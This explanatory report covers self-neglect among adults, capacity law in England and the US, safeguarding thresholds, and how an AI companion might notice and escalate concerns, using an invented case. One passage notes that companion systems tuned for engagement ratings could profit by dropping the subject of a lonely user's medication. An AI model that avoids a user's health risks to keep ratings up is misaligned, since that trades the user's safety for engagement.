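# When an AI companion should act on signs that its user is neglecting their own health

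## What self-neglect is and why an AI companion may notice it

Self-neglect occurs when an adult cannot or will not meet their own basic needs, to a degree that endangers their health or safety. They may stop washing, eat too little, leave prescriptions at the pharmacy or let rubbish fill the kitchen. Nobody else is doing the harm. Social workers and doctors have long disagreed about when to step in, whom to tell and when to accept a refusal of help.

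A companion system is an AI app, phone service or robot that holds repeated personal conversations with the same user. Someone may talk to it every day but go weeks without seeing a relative or nurse. Its makers now also have to decide what it should do when that person seems to be getting worse.

*Self–Neglect in Older Adults* (Kaplan, 2025), an entry in the Merck Manual for clinicians, lists the usual forms of self-neglect: poor hygiene, unpaid bills, a dirty or crumbling home, too little food in the house, not seeing a doctor about serious symptoms, and taking medicines wrongly or not at all. *An overview of self-neglect* (Sanders, 2022), a review for the Scottish charity Iriss, adds hoarding, going without necessary medical aids, and refusing to let in the gas or water company.

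Most self-neglect involves refusing care. Pickens, Burnett and colleagues (2023) call refusal a cardinal feature of the condition in *Meeting the challenges in conducting research in vulnerable older adults with self-neglect*. The paper draws on field notes from a Houston team that had enrolled more than 300 older adults who neglected themselves in its studies. Many of the people the team met had advanced disease and had not sought care for years, some for decades. Others had a doctor and a prescription but left their wounds undressed, their blood sugar unmeasured and their walking frames unused.

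### Whether a deliberate choice counts

Sanders found that researchers have no agreed definition of self-neglect. They use the term both for people who cannot look after themselves and for people who will not. American and English officials also define it differently.

In the United States, state and local Adult Protective Services (APS) agencies investigate reports of abuse, neglect and self-neglect of adults. The Administration for Community Living, the federal agency for ageing and disability, set their first binding federal standards in its rule *Adult Protective Services* (2024). The rule defines self-neglect as "a serious risk of imminent harm" that arises when an adult cannot perform essential self-care tasks because of impairment or "diminished capacity". These tasks include getting food, clothing, shelter and medical care, and managing one's own money.

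The draft had no such threshold of harm. Commenters objected that it made too little allowance for informed, voluntary choices, such as avoiding doctors or living in dirty surroundings. The agency agreed that distinguishing choice from inability was critical. It told APS programmes to presume that adults can choose how they live unless a court has found otherwise, and added the words about serious and imminent harm. States have until May 2028 to comply. They may adopt a wider definition but not a narrower one.

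Outside the rule, American definitions are less consistent. Pickens and colleagues read the main national definitions as excluding a competent person who knowingly accepts the consequences, but they note that state laws seldom separate intentional from unintentional self-neglect. Kaplan's definition for clinicians covers "inability or unwillingness". An American doctor and investigator can therefore use "self-neglect" for different groups of people.

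The English wording describes conduct and does not specify a cause. *Mapping and review of self-neglect policies and procedures from safeguarding adults boards* reports that before 2014, English safeguarding (the duties of public bodies to protect adults at risk) dealt with harm by other people, and many worried that people who neglected themselves had no clear route to help. The statutory guidance under the Care Act 2014 then added self-neglect to safeguarding. Coventry City Council quotes the guidance as covering "neglecting to care for one's personal hygiene, health or surroundings", including hoarding. This wording does not require impairment or imminent danger. The Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE) refers to "inability or unwillingness", and the Salford Safeguarding Adults Board includes people who are not looking after themselves "whether they have mental capacity or not".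 In law, mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time.

In England, a council must make a section 42 enquiry when an adult with care needs seems at risk and unable to protect themselves. Whether self-neglect leads to one depends on how far the person can still control their own behaviour. The Cumbria Safeguarding Adults Board (2024) warns practitioners that many decisions will depend on the person's capacity to make an informed choice, and that this capacity is hard to assess in someone suspicious of outsiders.

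The US federal definition therefore excludes people who competently refuse help, while the English guidance includes them and leaves the response to be decided afterwards. The English order is more useful for designing an AI companion, because a companion can learn that someone has stopped eating properly well before anyone can tell why. Kaplan thinks social workers are often best placed to tell self-neglect from an unpopular way of living, but admits that the distinction can be difficult.

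Some practitioners dislike the term "self-neglect", though nobody has yet agreed on a better one. The Adult Protective Services Technical Assistance Resource Center's *An Overview of APS Self-Neglect Cases Using NAMRS Data* (2024) reports the complaint that it blames the "self" for what is often a breakdown of family and community support.

### Who is affected

Self-neglect is the concern that people most often report to adult protective services (APS). The latest national figures, from the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*, cover the year to September 2023. In that year, 51.5% of investigations involved self-neglect. Investigators confirmed some form of maltreatment for 303,338 people, of whom 197,956, or about 65%, were neglecting themselves, more than all the other types combined. They confirmed 45.7% of self-neglect allegations, compared with 16.3%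 of allegations of neglect by a carer. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 briefing for Congress, *Adult Protective Services*, has no newer figures.

The share of APS clients with a self-neglect allegation varied by state from 20% to 88% in fiscal 2022, and the Resource Center cautions that Texas investigates enough such cases to strongly influence its data. Unlike in the national data, financial exploitation ranked first in Illinois in fiscal 2024, at 25.05% of reports, with self-neglect at 22.06%, according to the Illinois Department on Aging's *What is abuse, neglect, exploitation & self-neglect?* States also compiled the 2023 figures under an older reporting definition that had no threshold of imminent harm, so the new rule could change the count.

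Estimates of how many people neglect themselves without any agency knowing are much less certain. *Elder Self-Neglect*, a research brief from the University of Southern California, gives a range of 18.4% to 29.1% of older adults living in the community. Sanders cites data from Scottish family doctors' caseloads showing 166 to 211 cases per 100,000 people, or roughly 0.2%. This hundredfold gap is probably due partly to the ages in each count and partly to the difference between screening people and waiting for a doctor to spot them. Neither figure is a safe basis for guessing how many of a companion's users are at risk.

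The studies agree more on who is at risk of self-neglect. The risk is higher among people who are older, poor, living alone, depressed, in pain, or losing memory or physical function. Among Adult Protective Services (APS) clients with self-neglect allegations in fiscal 2022, 80% had at least one disability and 42% had a diagnosed mental health condition, most often dementia. Younger adults neglect themselves too, often alongside severe mental illness or addiction. APS figures undercount these younger adults because the programmes that serve people under 60 or 65 take only those with a disability.

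### What a companion can pick up

People who neglect themselves rarely report it. Across all kinds of maltreatment, the adults concerned were a source of the report in under 5% of Adult Protective Services investigations in 2023, while professionals were a source in 57.4%. The signs also develop slowly. According to the USC brief, they may be subtle or unnoticeable at first, and the older person and those around them may not recognise what is changing.

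At a yearly visit, a doctor can weigh a patient, take blood and examine her feet, but then doesn't see her for another year. An AI companion can't do these tests, but it may talk with her three hundred times between visits. It can notice that she has had toast for supper four nights in a row, that her repeat prescription has been waiting since March, or that she has told the same story twice in ten minutes. If it handles speech, it can compare her voice with last month's and detect slurring or longer pauses for words. An unanswered call can also be a sign if she always answers at six.

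Some of Kaplan's warning signs could come up in ordinary conversation, such as no food in the house, disconnected utilities and tablets not taken. Detecting others, such as pressure sores, body odour and an unsanitary home, requires somebody in the room, or at least a camera that the user has agreed to.

The bigger weakness is that a companion mostly hears what the user chooses to tell it. The Houston team learned not to rely on what participants said and began counting their pills, because participants commonly overstated what they could do for themselves and some denied illnesses they later admitted to having. During home visits, the team also found four medical emergencies: two people with life-threatening potassium levels, one with a resting heart rate of 28, and one with blood glucose above 600 mg/dl, several times the normal level. All four said they felt "fine" and at first refused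 to seek urgent care. The team immediately told their APS caseworkers, who persuaded them to go.

These field notes don't record how often people who said they were "fine" were right. They do show that people in danger of dying can sincerely say they are fine, and that someone who turns down one visitor may listen to another.

### Five things it could do

A companion that has picked up something worrying has five possible actions, in order of how much each takes out of the user's hands:

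1. Ask. The companion raises what it has heard: what she ate today, whether the tablets upset her stomach. The answer may settle the matter, for instance if she has been eating at a neighbour's.
2. Urge. It states the concern openly and presses for a particular step, such as ringing the pharmacist tomorrow morning.
3. Offer practical help. With her agreement it removes an obstacle, by booking the appointment or setting up a grocery delivery.
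4. Tell a named contact, meaning a person whom the user has chosen in advance to be told if something seems wrong.
5. Report to a service: APS in the United States, the council's safeguarding team in England, or an ambulance if she is in immediate danger.

Asking and urging stay within the conversation, and practical help goes outside it only as far as the user allows. Telling a contact or a service is escalation, because it involves another person whether or not she wants that at the time. The companion doesn't have to take these steps in order. If her speech suddenly slurs, it shouldn't start with a tactful question and work up from there.

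A report to Adult Protective Services (APS) doesn't guarantee help either. APS agencies received about 1.53 million reports in fiscal 2023 and accepted 57.8% of them for investigation. They confirmed maltreatment for roughly a third of the people they investigated, although in most states a person can get help without a confirmed finding.

A company that runs an AI companion usually earns more when users return often and rate their conversations highly, and some companies train their models to raise those ratings. Pressing a lonely user about her medication may make her return less often and give lower ratings, so the company can profit from a system that drops the subject.

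### One case in three versions

This report uses an invented case to test the arguments and the evidence. Mrs Hallam is 79 and lives alone. She has type 2 diabetes and skips her tablets on most days. Each week she eats a little less. She talks to an AI companion every evening and likes it. When it asks how she is, she says she is fine.

In version A, she understands the risk and refuses help. She can explain what the tablets are for and what years of high blood sugar can do to her eyes and feet. She says the tablets make her feel sick and that at her age she would rather enjoy the evenings. She does not want the doctor, meal deliveries or a call to her son.

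In version B, she agrees with the companion but never acts. She promises to start again tomorrow and to have some shopping delivered. The next evening she has done neither, and she promises again. She may lack executive capacity, the ability to carry out a decision as distinct from the ability to explain it.

In version C she no longer follows the explanation. When the companion asks her to put in her own words what the tablets do, she talks about her late husband's heart pills. A minute later she asks which tablets the companion means.

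The US federal definition would probably exclude version A, since she can take the tablets and has decided not to. It covers version C once the danger is serious and close. It would cover version B if some impairment explains why she doesn't do what she promised, but a companion can't diagnose that. The wording used in England could describe all three.

Certain diabetes tablets can push blood sugar dangerously low in a person who is barely eating, so urging them to take their tablets could be bad advice. It is safer for the companion to urge them to call a pharmacist or doctor.

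Version B is the easiest to miss because Mrs Hallam sincerely agrees and thanks the companion every time they talk. A doctor who saw her once a year would record that she had accepted treatment. Someone would notice the problem only by asking again on Thursday and learning that the box is still full.

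## Legal tests of whether a person can decide for themselves

Whether anyone may overrule Mrs Hallam about her tablets depends largely on whether she can make that decision herself. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test. American clinicians mostly assess four abilities that two researchers in the 1980s drew from court decisions. Under both approaches, assessors rely heavily on an interview, and some people who neglect themselves do very well in interviews.

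### The Mental Capacity Act, step by step

The Act opens with five principles:

1. An assessor must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person is unable to decide.
4. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in that person's best interests.
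5. Before acting, they must consider whether they could achieve the same purpose with less restriction of the person's rights and freedom.

A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if, at the time, they are unable to make it because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The impairment can be temporary. Old age, an unkempt appearance or odd behaviour alone does not prove incapacity. Whoever alleges incapacity must show that it is more likely than not, which is the ordinary civil standard of proof.

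Being unable to decide means failing in at least one of four abilities:

- understanding the information relevant to the decision;
- retaining it;
- using or weighing it in the course of deciding;
- communicating the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means.

The Act sets a modest standard for these four abilities. A person counts as understanding the relevant information if they can follow an explanation of it in simple words or pictures, and remembering it for a short time can be enough. That information includes the foreseeable consequences of choosing either way and of failing to decide. The consequences of failing to decide matter in self-neglect, where people often leave their tablets untaken without having decided to. Section 3, which contains the four abilities, still had this wording in August 2026.

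The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) call section 3 a "functional" test because it concerns how a person reaches a decision. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an assessor must first ask whether the person can make the decision, and then ask whether an impairment is the cause only if they can't. An assessor who begins with the diagnosis is likely to interpret every answer based on it.

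If the person does lack capacity, whoever decides for them must consider their past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The decision-maker must also, where practicable, consult anyone the person has named for that purpose. Mrs Hallam's son, as her companion's named contact, could therefore have a recognised role later if she has made clear that she wants him consulted about her health.

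Professionals must also have regard to a 2007 Code of Practice. The government consulted on a new draft in 2022 but did not take it forward. In October 2025 it announced another consultation, on the rules for authorising restrictive care, to inform a final Code. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* describes the scope and timing of the final Code as unclear, and advises professionals to depart from the 2007 Code where later judgments have overtaken it. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Capacity Report*, noted in September that the health department had still not published the guidance it promised after that year's Supreme Court ruling on deprivation of liberty. Professionals dealing with hard cases of self-neglect will therefore find the useful guidance in the judgments.

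### The American test and the tools built on it

Appelbaum and Grisso set out four abilities in *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988). A patient should be able to express a choice, understand the relevant facts, appreciate what those facts mean for their own situation, and reason about the options. American law on capacity differs between states, but clinicians commonly organise assessments around these four abilities.

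English law has no exact counterpart to appreciation. Mrs Hallam might correctly repeat that high blood sugar damages people's eyes, yet be certain, for no reason she can give, that it cannot damage hers. An American assessor would record that she understands the information but does not appreciate it. In *Hemachandran* (2024), the Court of Appeal in England held that a patient who disbelieves an objectively verifiable medical consensus may be unable to understand or weigh the information, but that the disbelief does not automatically prove this inability.

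Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi turned the four abilities into a structured interview in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). The clinician explains the patient's condition and treatment options, asks the patient to explain them back in their own words, and scores the replies. The interview takes around 20 minutes. It deliberately has no pass mark, so the clinician must judge whether the scores are good enough for the decision at hand.

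Without a structure of this kind, doctors can disagree badly. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson et al., 1997), five doctors judged the same recorded interviews and agreed on only 56% of the patients with mild Alzheimer's, little better than chance. *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (Cairns et al., 2005) found much better agreement. Two clinicians separately interviewed the same 55 patients, using the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and reached a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because borderline cases are more common in mild Alzheimer's than on a psychiatric ward.

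Doctors also overlook incapacity more often than they wrongly diagnose it. In *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (2011), Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson reviewed the research and found that doctors recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity. The reviewers favoured another short interview, the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which is based on the medical decision the patient actually faces.

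All these figures concern how people answer questions about treatment, mostly in hospital. Two assessors could agree completely that Mrs Hallam gave excellent answers without knowing that she hasn't opened the box since Sunday.

### People who can explain a plan and not carry it out

Mrs Hallam's trouble in version B may be a failure of executive capacity, which clinicians call executive dysfunction. In *Self-neglect, hoarding, executive functioning and the law*, Spencer-Lane (2024) treats this as an umbrella term for difficulties with a range of mental functions, such as planning and starting tasks, that researchers commonly locate in the brain's frontal lobes. Spencer-Lane, a lawyer, links it to conditions including brain injury, autism, obsessive compulsive disorder and hoarding.

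Some people with frontal lobe damage do well in interviews and tests despite marked difficulties in everyday life, which neuropsychologists call the "frontal lobe paradox". In an interview, the assessor picks the subject, asks one thing at a time and keeps the person on it, in a quiet room, so the person relies much less on the damaged part of the brain. At home, Mrs Hallam would have to remember the tablets unprompted, stop what she was doing, find the box and deal with the nausea afterwards.

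In *Assessing capacity in suspected cases of self-neglect* (2008), Naik, a geriatrician, and colleagues proposed that assessors ask the person both to explain a decision and to demonstrate that they can carry it out. For medicines, the assessor would ask Mrs Hallam how she manages her tablets, then ask her to fetch them and show what she does. If what she does differs from what she said, the assessor has found a discrepancy that further questions alone would not have revealed.

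A person who has trouble starting tasks unprompted could still pass a demonstration, because the visitor who says "show me" supplies a prompt that may be missing on other days. A person could also fail because of arthritis, bad eyesight or a childproof lid, none of which affects the ability to decide. Observing the person repeatedly on ordinary days would give better evidence than one demonstration. This fits a finding in *Self-neglect and capacity*, by Arrowsmith and Catherall, that England's care inspectors looked favourably on assessments spread over several weeks.

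### How English judges have treated executive capacity

The Act does not mention executive capacity. A judge who hears that someone "can talk the talk but not walk the walk" still has to connect this to one of the four abilities. In disputed cases, judges most often rely on the person's inability to use or weigh information.

*Warrington Borough Council v Y* (2023) shows what can make that connection. Y was in her early twenties and had a serious brain injury from a road accident. The Court of Protection, which rules on capacity in England and Wales, had to determine whether she could make decisions about her care and where she lived. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Executive capacity and the Court of Protection* describes two experts' disagreement. Dr Todd, a neuropsychologist, diagnosed dysexecutive syndrome and warned of the frontal lobe paradox. Dr Grace, a neuropsychiatrist, thought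 that Y was impulsive mainly when highly agitated, that she had been so before the accident, and that, like everyone else, she risked making bad decisions when anxious or angry.

Mr Justice Hayden preferred Dr Todd's opinion, partly because of what Y's father had seen. Before the accident, as Spencer-Lane recounts, Y could check over her motorbike, take it for its annual test and complete the paperwork. Afterwards she would start a task and forget what came next. Her father could compare how she lived before and after the accident, which neither expert could do from an interview.

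The judge nevertheless held that neither executive dysfunction nor lack of insight is "synonymous" with the legal test. He also took seriously Dr Grace's warning that a gap between knowing and doing is not always a sign of illness. Many healthy people, for example, pay for a gym membership and then stop going.

An appeal two years later showed that judges can still get this wrong. CT, a man in his fifties with a childhood head injury, epilepsy and dysexecutive syndrome, had spent long periods living on the street. In hospital he refused treatment and care, including help with incontinence that was damaging his skin. The court had nine assessments of his capacity. Five found that he lacked it, three found that he had it, and the remaining one was a joint assessment in which the two doctors and the social work manager disagreed. Most of the disagreement across the assessments was between clinicians,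 who doubted his capacity, and social workers, who did not.

The first judge found that CT lacked capacity because he could not weigh the fact that he had mental impairments that affected his decisions. Theis (2025), in *CT (Capacity), Re*, overturned this finding. The reasoning was circular because it held that CT's impairments stopped him from weighing the effect of those same impairments. Under that approach, almost anyone who disputed the effects of their mental impairment would be found to lack capacity. The first judge also had not explained why he set aside recent assessments in which CT recognised how frail he had become. CT had told one assessor that he could no longer manage on the street without help.

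Theis did not decide whether CT had capacity, and sent that question back. The judgment includes a checklist that applies directly to self-neglect. Insight is a clinical concept and is not part of the legal test. An assessor who relies on a person's lack of insight must record what they mean by it and how it affects a statutory ability, such as weighing information. Assessors must tell the person the relevant information and help them understand it, rather than wait for them to raise it themselves. They must also avoid "pathologising disagreements".

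The two judgments are consistent if an assessor distinguishes a person's conduct from their diagnosis. Requiring Mrs Hallam to accept that she has executive dysfunction would repeat the mistake in CT's case. It seems legitimate to tell her that she has promised to restart the tablets on nine evenings and taken none, and to ask what she thinks will happen this time, because the likely result of relying on another promise is a foreseeable consequence of the decision. Spencer-Lane similarly recommends finding out whether the person, with support, can understand the mismatch between what they say and what they do.

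### Hoarding and the risk of requiring agreement

*AC and GC* (2022) concerned a 92-year-old woman with dementia, AC, and the son who cared for her, GC. Both had a diagnosis of hoarding disorder. Martineau (2022), in *Items and belongings*, summarises the information that the court thought a person must handle when deciding about their belongings:

- how far the volume of things stops people using important rooms;
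- whether residents can move about safely;
- hazards such as fire, vermin and blocked washing facilities;
- danger to the structure of the building;
- that removing hazardous amounts is possible, and desirable on a "normal" view of what is useful.

The court found that neither mother nor son could make decisions about their belongings. But GC did have the capacity to take part in the court case, which shows how much capacity depends on the particular decision. Martineau points out that the court never specified in its judgment which of the four abilities either of them lacked.

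That omission is a weakness, especially given the final item on the list. Someone who hoards newspapers may fully understand that other people would throw them away, but value them more. If they must see disposal as desirable to be judged to have capacity, they almost have to agree with the assessor. The mental health charity Mind argued in CT's case that agreement could become a "de facto requirement for capacity".

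In *A Local Authority v X* (2023), X had lived in a council maisonette for over 27 years, and the clutter had reached the top of the scale that services use to rate it. According to 39 Essex Chambers, the judge found that X's mental impairments left her unable to use and weigh the effect of her actions on her tenancy or to engage with the therapy on offer.

X and AC were both found to lack capacity, but the outcomes differed. X had to leave home temporarily while contractors cleared it, despite threatening suicide, because years of patient work by several services had changed little. AC was allowed to go home from residential care for a ten-week trial, with 17 conditions aimed mostly at her son. The judge gave great weight to her 40 years in the house and her wish to live with GC and her cat, which shows that a person's wishes can decide the case even when they lack capacity.

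### When a person refuses to be assessed

*An awful state* (Brownhill, 2024) criticises professionals who, when a person refuses to be assessed, record that the presumption of capacity applies and close the file. Brownhill, a barrister, argues that the presumption protects a person's right to decide and is no "shield for inaction". An assessor does not need a formal diagnosis before starting. The strongest assessments draw on what people do and have done in their lives, as well as on what they say.

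An anonymous reader replied that social workers constantly hear about executive capacity but don't get the training or access to psychologists they need to judge it. The reader thought the idea could easily be applied to anyone who disagrees with a professional. Another commenter, who had carried out hundreds of assessments, could not recall ever being challenged for finding that someone lacked capacity, but had come under pressure after finding that someone could decide. These are two people's experiences, but they suggest that assessors can be wrong both when they find that someone has capacity and when they find that someone lacks it.

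Karim and Hurst report in *Presumption of capacity* that the Court of Protection, in the 2025 case *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council*, confirmed that the presumption of capacity holds until someone clearly rebuts it, even when a person refuses assessment or behaves in a challenging way. The court also gave limited weight to expert opinions based only on documents. This is compatible with Brownhill's position that a refusal to be assessed proves neither capacity nor incapacity, so professionals have to keep looking for other evidence.

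An AI companion's records could provide some of that evidence, depending on how they were used. If a psychiatrist read six months of Mrs Hallam's conversations but never met her, the resulting opinion would be based only on written records, and courts treat such opinions cautiously. A dated record of promises and missed doses would be closer to the account that Y's father gave. Unless somebody had looked in the box, though, that record would still consist mainly of her own statements.

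### Whether the test should be stricter when more is at stake

Drane's *The Many Faces of Competency* (1985) proposed three standards of competence for medical decisions. To accept a safe and effective treatment, a patient need only be aware of what is happening and go along with it. Where the benefits are less certain, the patient must understand the options and risks. To refuse treatment that would prevent death or serious harm, the patient must appreciate the consequences and give reasons that make sense given their own values.

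Buchanan and Brock gave the fullest defence of such a sliding standard in *Deciding for Others* (1989). An assessor can err by taking a decision away from someone who could have made it, or by leaving someone who can't decide to suffer the result. The second error becomes more serious as the possible harm grows, so Buchanan and Brock would demand more ability before letting the choice stand. They accept that the same patient may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, odd as that looks.

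Critics find that asymmetry hard to justify. Mrs Hallam needs roughly the same facts to accept her tablets as to refuse them. If she can accept with a nod but must give reasons to refuse, she faces the harder test because her doctor disagrees with her. An assessor who dislikes a choice can call it dangerous, raise the standard and find that the person lacks capacity. Wicclair argued against tying the standard to risk in *Patient Decision-Making Capacity and Risk* (1991). In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990), Culver and Gert wanted doctors to judge whether a patient is competent separately from whether overruling them is justified.

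Defenders of this asymmetry can reply that accepting and refusing treatment carry different risks, and that little goes wrong if a patient wrongly thought competent accepts a good treatment. This is a sound reason to examine dangerous refusals more closely, but it doesn't justify requiring the person to be cleverer or more articulate to refuse. A hospital can spend more time on an assessment, get a second opinion and insist on better evidence while applying the same test to both decisions.

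English law now comes close to that position. Before the Act, in *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson said that a more serious decision called for greater capacity. Under the Act, the standard of proof is the same for every decision, and Theis repeats the rule that the outcome of a decision is irrelevant to whether the person can make it. The stakes still matter because they affect what the person must understand and weigh. If a choice could end in blindness, for example, the person has to be able to consider that risk. A higher risk is therefore a reason for a companion to seek a proper assessment sooner, but not grounds for it to decide that Mrs Hallam lacks capacity.

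### Applying the tests to Mrs Hallam

An assessor would begin by considering separately whether she can decide about taking the tablets, accepting meal deliveries and letting someone call her son, because she might be able to make only some of these decisions. To decide about the tablets, she needs to know what they do, why they may be making her sick, what else a doctor could offer, and what is likely to happen if she takes them, stops them or puts off deciding.

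A companion can help with parts of the assessment, but most steps eventually need someone who can see her.

| Step | What a companion can contribute | What needs another person |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Simple explanations, repeated, and her account in her own words | A clinician to settle which facts and risks apply to her |
| Retaining | Whether she remembers long enough to answer | An assessor to check for poor hearing, tiredness or illness |
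| Using or weighing | Her reasons, and whether they stay consistent over weeks | An assessor to judge whether she cannot weigh a risk or simply values it differently |
| Carrying it out | Dated promises and her later reports | Someone at home to look at the tablets and the food, or a sensor she has agreed to |
| Finding the cause | Changes in speech or memory, with dates | A clinician to examine her and consider dementia, depression, infection or drug effects |

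In version A, she appears to have all four abilities. She knows the consequences, applies them to her own eyes and feet, and gives a reason based on what she values. She is therefore still presumed to have capacity and has the right to make an unwise choice. But she may not know that a doctor might find a treatment that doesn't make her sick, in which case she has been weighing nausea against blindness without knowing there was a third option. Telling her is part of supporting her decision. If she still refuses, her refusal wouldn't become evidence of incapacity, however many times the companion raised the subject.

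In Version B, the companion should offer help before anyone makes a finding about capacity. It could ask what got in the way this morning, and offer a reminder at breakfast or a call to the pharmacist. If that works, she needed a prompt. If it doesn't, there are several possible explanations, including that she can't start the task, or that she is agreeing out of politeness because she enjoys the company and wants to drop the subject. The second is an ordinary refusal that she hasn't voiced, and the companion may never be able to distinguish the two by talking with her each evening. An assessor needs to watch her try the task on several ordinary days, talk to people who knew her routines before, and then establish whether an impairment prevents her from using the information. The assessor could use the companion's record to decide where to look.

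In version C, she seems unable to understand or retain the explanation tonight. Before concluding that she can't, the companion should try shorter sentences, with one fact at a time. Her confusion might pass, and the Act allows for temporary incapacity, so an assessor might postpone the decision about long-term tablets until she is better. But sudden confusion in a woman with diabetes who is eating very little can mean dangerously low or high blood sugar, and she needs urgent medical help before anyone assesses her capacity. If the confusion came on over months, a clinician should visit next to examine her and find out why.

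## When social services must respond and when they may override a refusal

If someone reported Mrs Hallam, a social worker might have to look into her case long before anyone had the power to change how she lives. An English council must enquire once it has good reason for suspicion, and it doesn't have to determine her mental capacity first. In the United States, each state decides which reports its APS programme takes on. A report doesn't give a social worker in either country the authority to make her eat or take her tablets.

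### The three conditions in England

Anyone may tell an English council that they are worried about an adult. Under the *Care Act 2014*, the council must make a section 42 enquiry if it has reasonable cause to suspect all of the following:

1. The adult has needs for care and support, whether or not the council is meeting them.
2. The adult is experiencing abuse or neglect, or is at risk of it.
3. Because of those needs, the adult is unable to protect themselves.

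The third condition is hard to apply to self-neglect because the person who needs protection is also the source of the danger. Under the statutory guidance, the decision depends on whether they can still control their own behaviour. According to the guidance, as quoted by Coventry City Council, self-neglect "may not prompt a section 42 enquiry" and councils decide case by case.

Version C of Mrs Hallam's case probably meets all three conditions, since a woman who can't follow what her tablets are for can hardly protect herself from missing them. In version A she may have no needs for care and support, and any she does have don't explain why she leaves the tablets in the box. Version B depends on whether something other than preference stops her from acting. The council might have to enquire to find out, but it needs only a reasonable suspicion to start. Nine broken promises from a woman who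 is eating less each week would be a fair basis for that suspicion.

The Act requires neither the person's consent to an enquiry nor an assessment of their capacity to give it. Codling, writing for the magazine Community Care, reports often hearing practitioners claim that they need consent first, or ask whether anyone has assessed the person's capacity.

Plymouth City Council's *The Local Authority's responsibilities under the Care Act 2014* describes an enquiry as anything from a conversation with the adult to a formal plan involving several agencies. The council must find out enough to decide who should act and what they should do, and it may properly decide that nobody should act.

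Under section 9 of the same Act, a council must also assess any adult who appears to need care and support. The adult can normally end this duty by refusing the assessment, but under section 11 a refusal doesn't end it if they are experiencing abuse or neglect or are at risk of it. A council that treats Mrs Hallam's case as a safeguarding matter must therefore carry on with the assessment as best it can if she refuses.

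### How local policies move the threshold

Safeguarding adults boards, which bring together the council, health services and police in each area, have turned the national guidance into quite different local policies. For *Mapping and review of self-neglect policies and procedures from safeguarding adults boards*, David Orr searched 133 board websites in 2021 and 2022 and found documents on self-neglect for 85 boards. Of these, 28 repeated without comment the guidance on whether self-neglect calls for a section 42 enquiry, and 15 did not mention the question.

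Some of the other boards were very reluctant to open enquiries. Bournemouth's board thought section 42 most likely to apply where another person's actions were causing serious harm. Lancashire's considered an enquiry disproportionate in most cases of self-neglect, and Lambeth's thought it usually the wrong response to a first concern. Devon's allowed one wherever the safeguarding worker judged it the most effective approach. Two people with similar self-neglect could therefore get different responses depending on where they lived. However, Orr reviewed documents rather than casework, and boards often revise their policies.

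In several areas, a refusal makes safeguarding more likely. Orr found some agreement that staff should consider safeguarding when a person declines support and the risk stays high. At Staffordshire County Council, for example, staff may treat a case as a safeguarding matter if an adult has declined an assessment or the proposed care and still seems at risk.

Most boards' documents set out three levels of response. Staff offer ordinary services or advice when the risk is low, work with other agencies when it is moderate, and refer the case to safeguarding or a high-risk panel when it is serious. Getting a case to a panel can be hard. Manchester had a 23-point checklist to confirm that staff had tried everything else, and Northamptonshire required proof that the person had capacity. Northamptonshire's rule could exclude Mrs Hallam in version B, because nobody yet knows whether she has capacity.

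Most concerns about adults in England don't lead to a section 42 enquiry. According to the official statistics in *Safeguarding adults, England, 2024 to 2025*, councils received an estimated 640,240 concerns and began 185,270 such enquiries in the year to March 2025, about 29 for every 100 concerns. Councils reported that they had reduced or removed the risk in 91.2% of the completed enquiries that identified one. These figures cover every kind of abuse and neglect, and councils judged their own results, so the 91.2% is a poor guide to how often an enquiry helps someone who neglects themselves.

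### What an enquiry cannot compel

A social worker making an enquiry has no right to enter Mrs Hallam's home. SCIE's *Gaining access to adults at risk of neglect or abuse* (2014, updated September 2025) contrasts this with Scotland and Wales, where social workers can obtain warrants to enter in safeguarding cases. The Care Act also ended English councils' power, dating from 1948, to remove people in need of care from their homes.

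If persuasion fails, the council has to rely on powers from elsewhere in the law:

- The Court of Protection can order access to a person who lacks capacity. While a case is pending, it can make interim orders if there is reason to believe that they do.
- A specially approved mental health professional may inspect the home of someone with a mental disorder who seems not to be receiving proper care, but may not force a way in.
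- A magistrate can issue a warrant for police to enter by force, with that professional and a doctor, if there is reasonable cause to suspect that a person with a mental disorder lives alone and cannot care for themselves. They may then take the person to a place of safety.
- Police can enter without a warrant to save life or limb.

Police can't use the last of these powers just because they are worried about someone's welfare. Courts have interpreted "life or limb" to mean a risk of serious bodily injury. Since 2023, under a policy called Right Care, Right Person, English forces have cut back on welfare checks, particularly for people already known to health and care services. A companion that asks the police to check on Mrs Hallam because she is eating less should not expect them to force entry. If she collapses during a call, the case for forced entry is much stronger, and the companion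 should ask for an ambulance straight away.

### Reporting and response in the United States

State law determines who must report self-neglect. In Texas, anyone with cause to believe that an older or disabled adult is in a state of neglect must report it, and the legal definition of neglect includes failing to provide for oneself. California places the duty on particular groups, including health practitioners, clergy, carers and police. New York has long had no general duty to report.

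In a few states, Adult Protective Services (APS) does not oversee self-neglect. Kelly Melekis reviewed the laws of all 50 states for *Elder Self-Neglect: Reporting and Response Without APS Oversight* (2019) and interviewed officials in those few. Some officials pointed to vague statutes. Others thought that an investigation designed around a victim and a perpetrator made little sense with only one person involved, or felt strongly that people who neglect themselves need support rather than an investigator. Vermont has traditionally directed them to its local agencies on ageing.

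The 2024 federal rule may force some of these states to change. Its current text, in eCFR's *Program administration*, bars states from narrowing the range of adults eligible for APS, so a state that leaves out self-neglect altogether seems not to comply.

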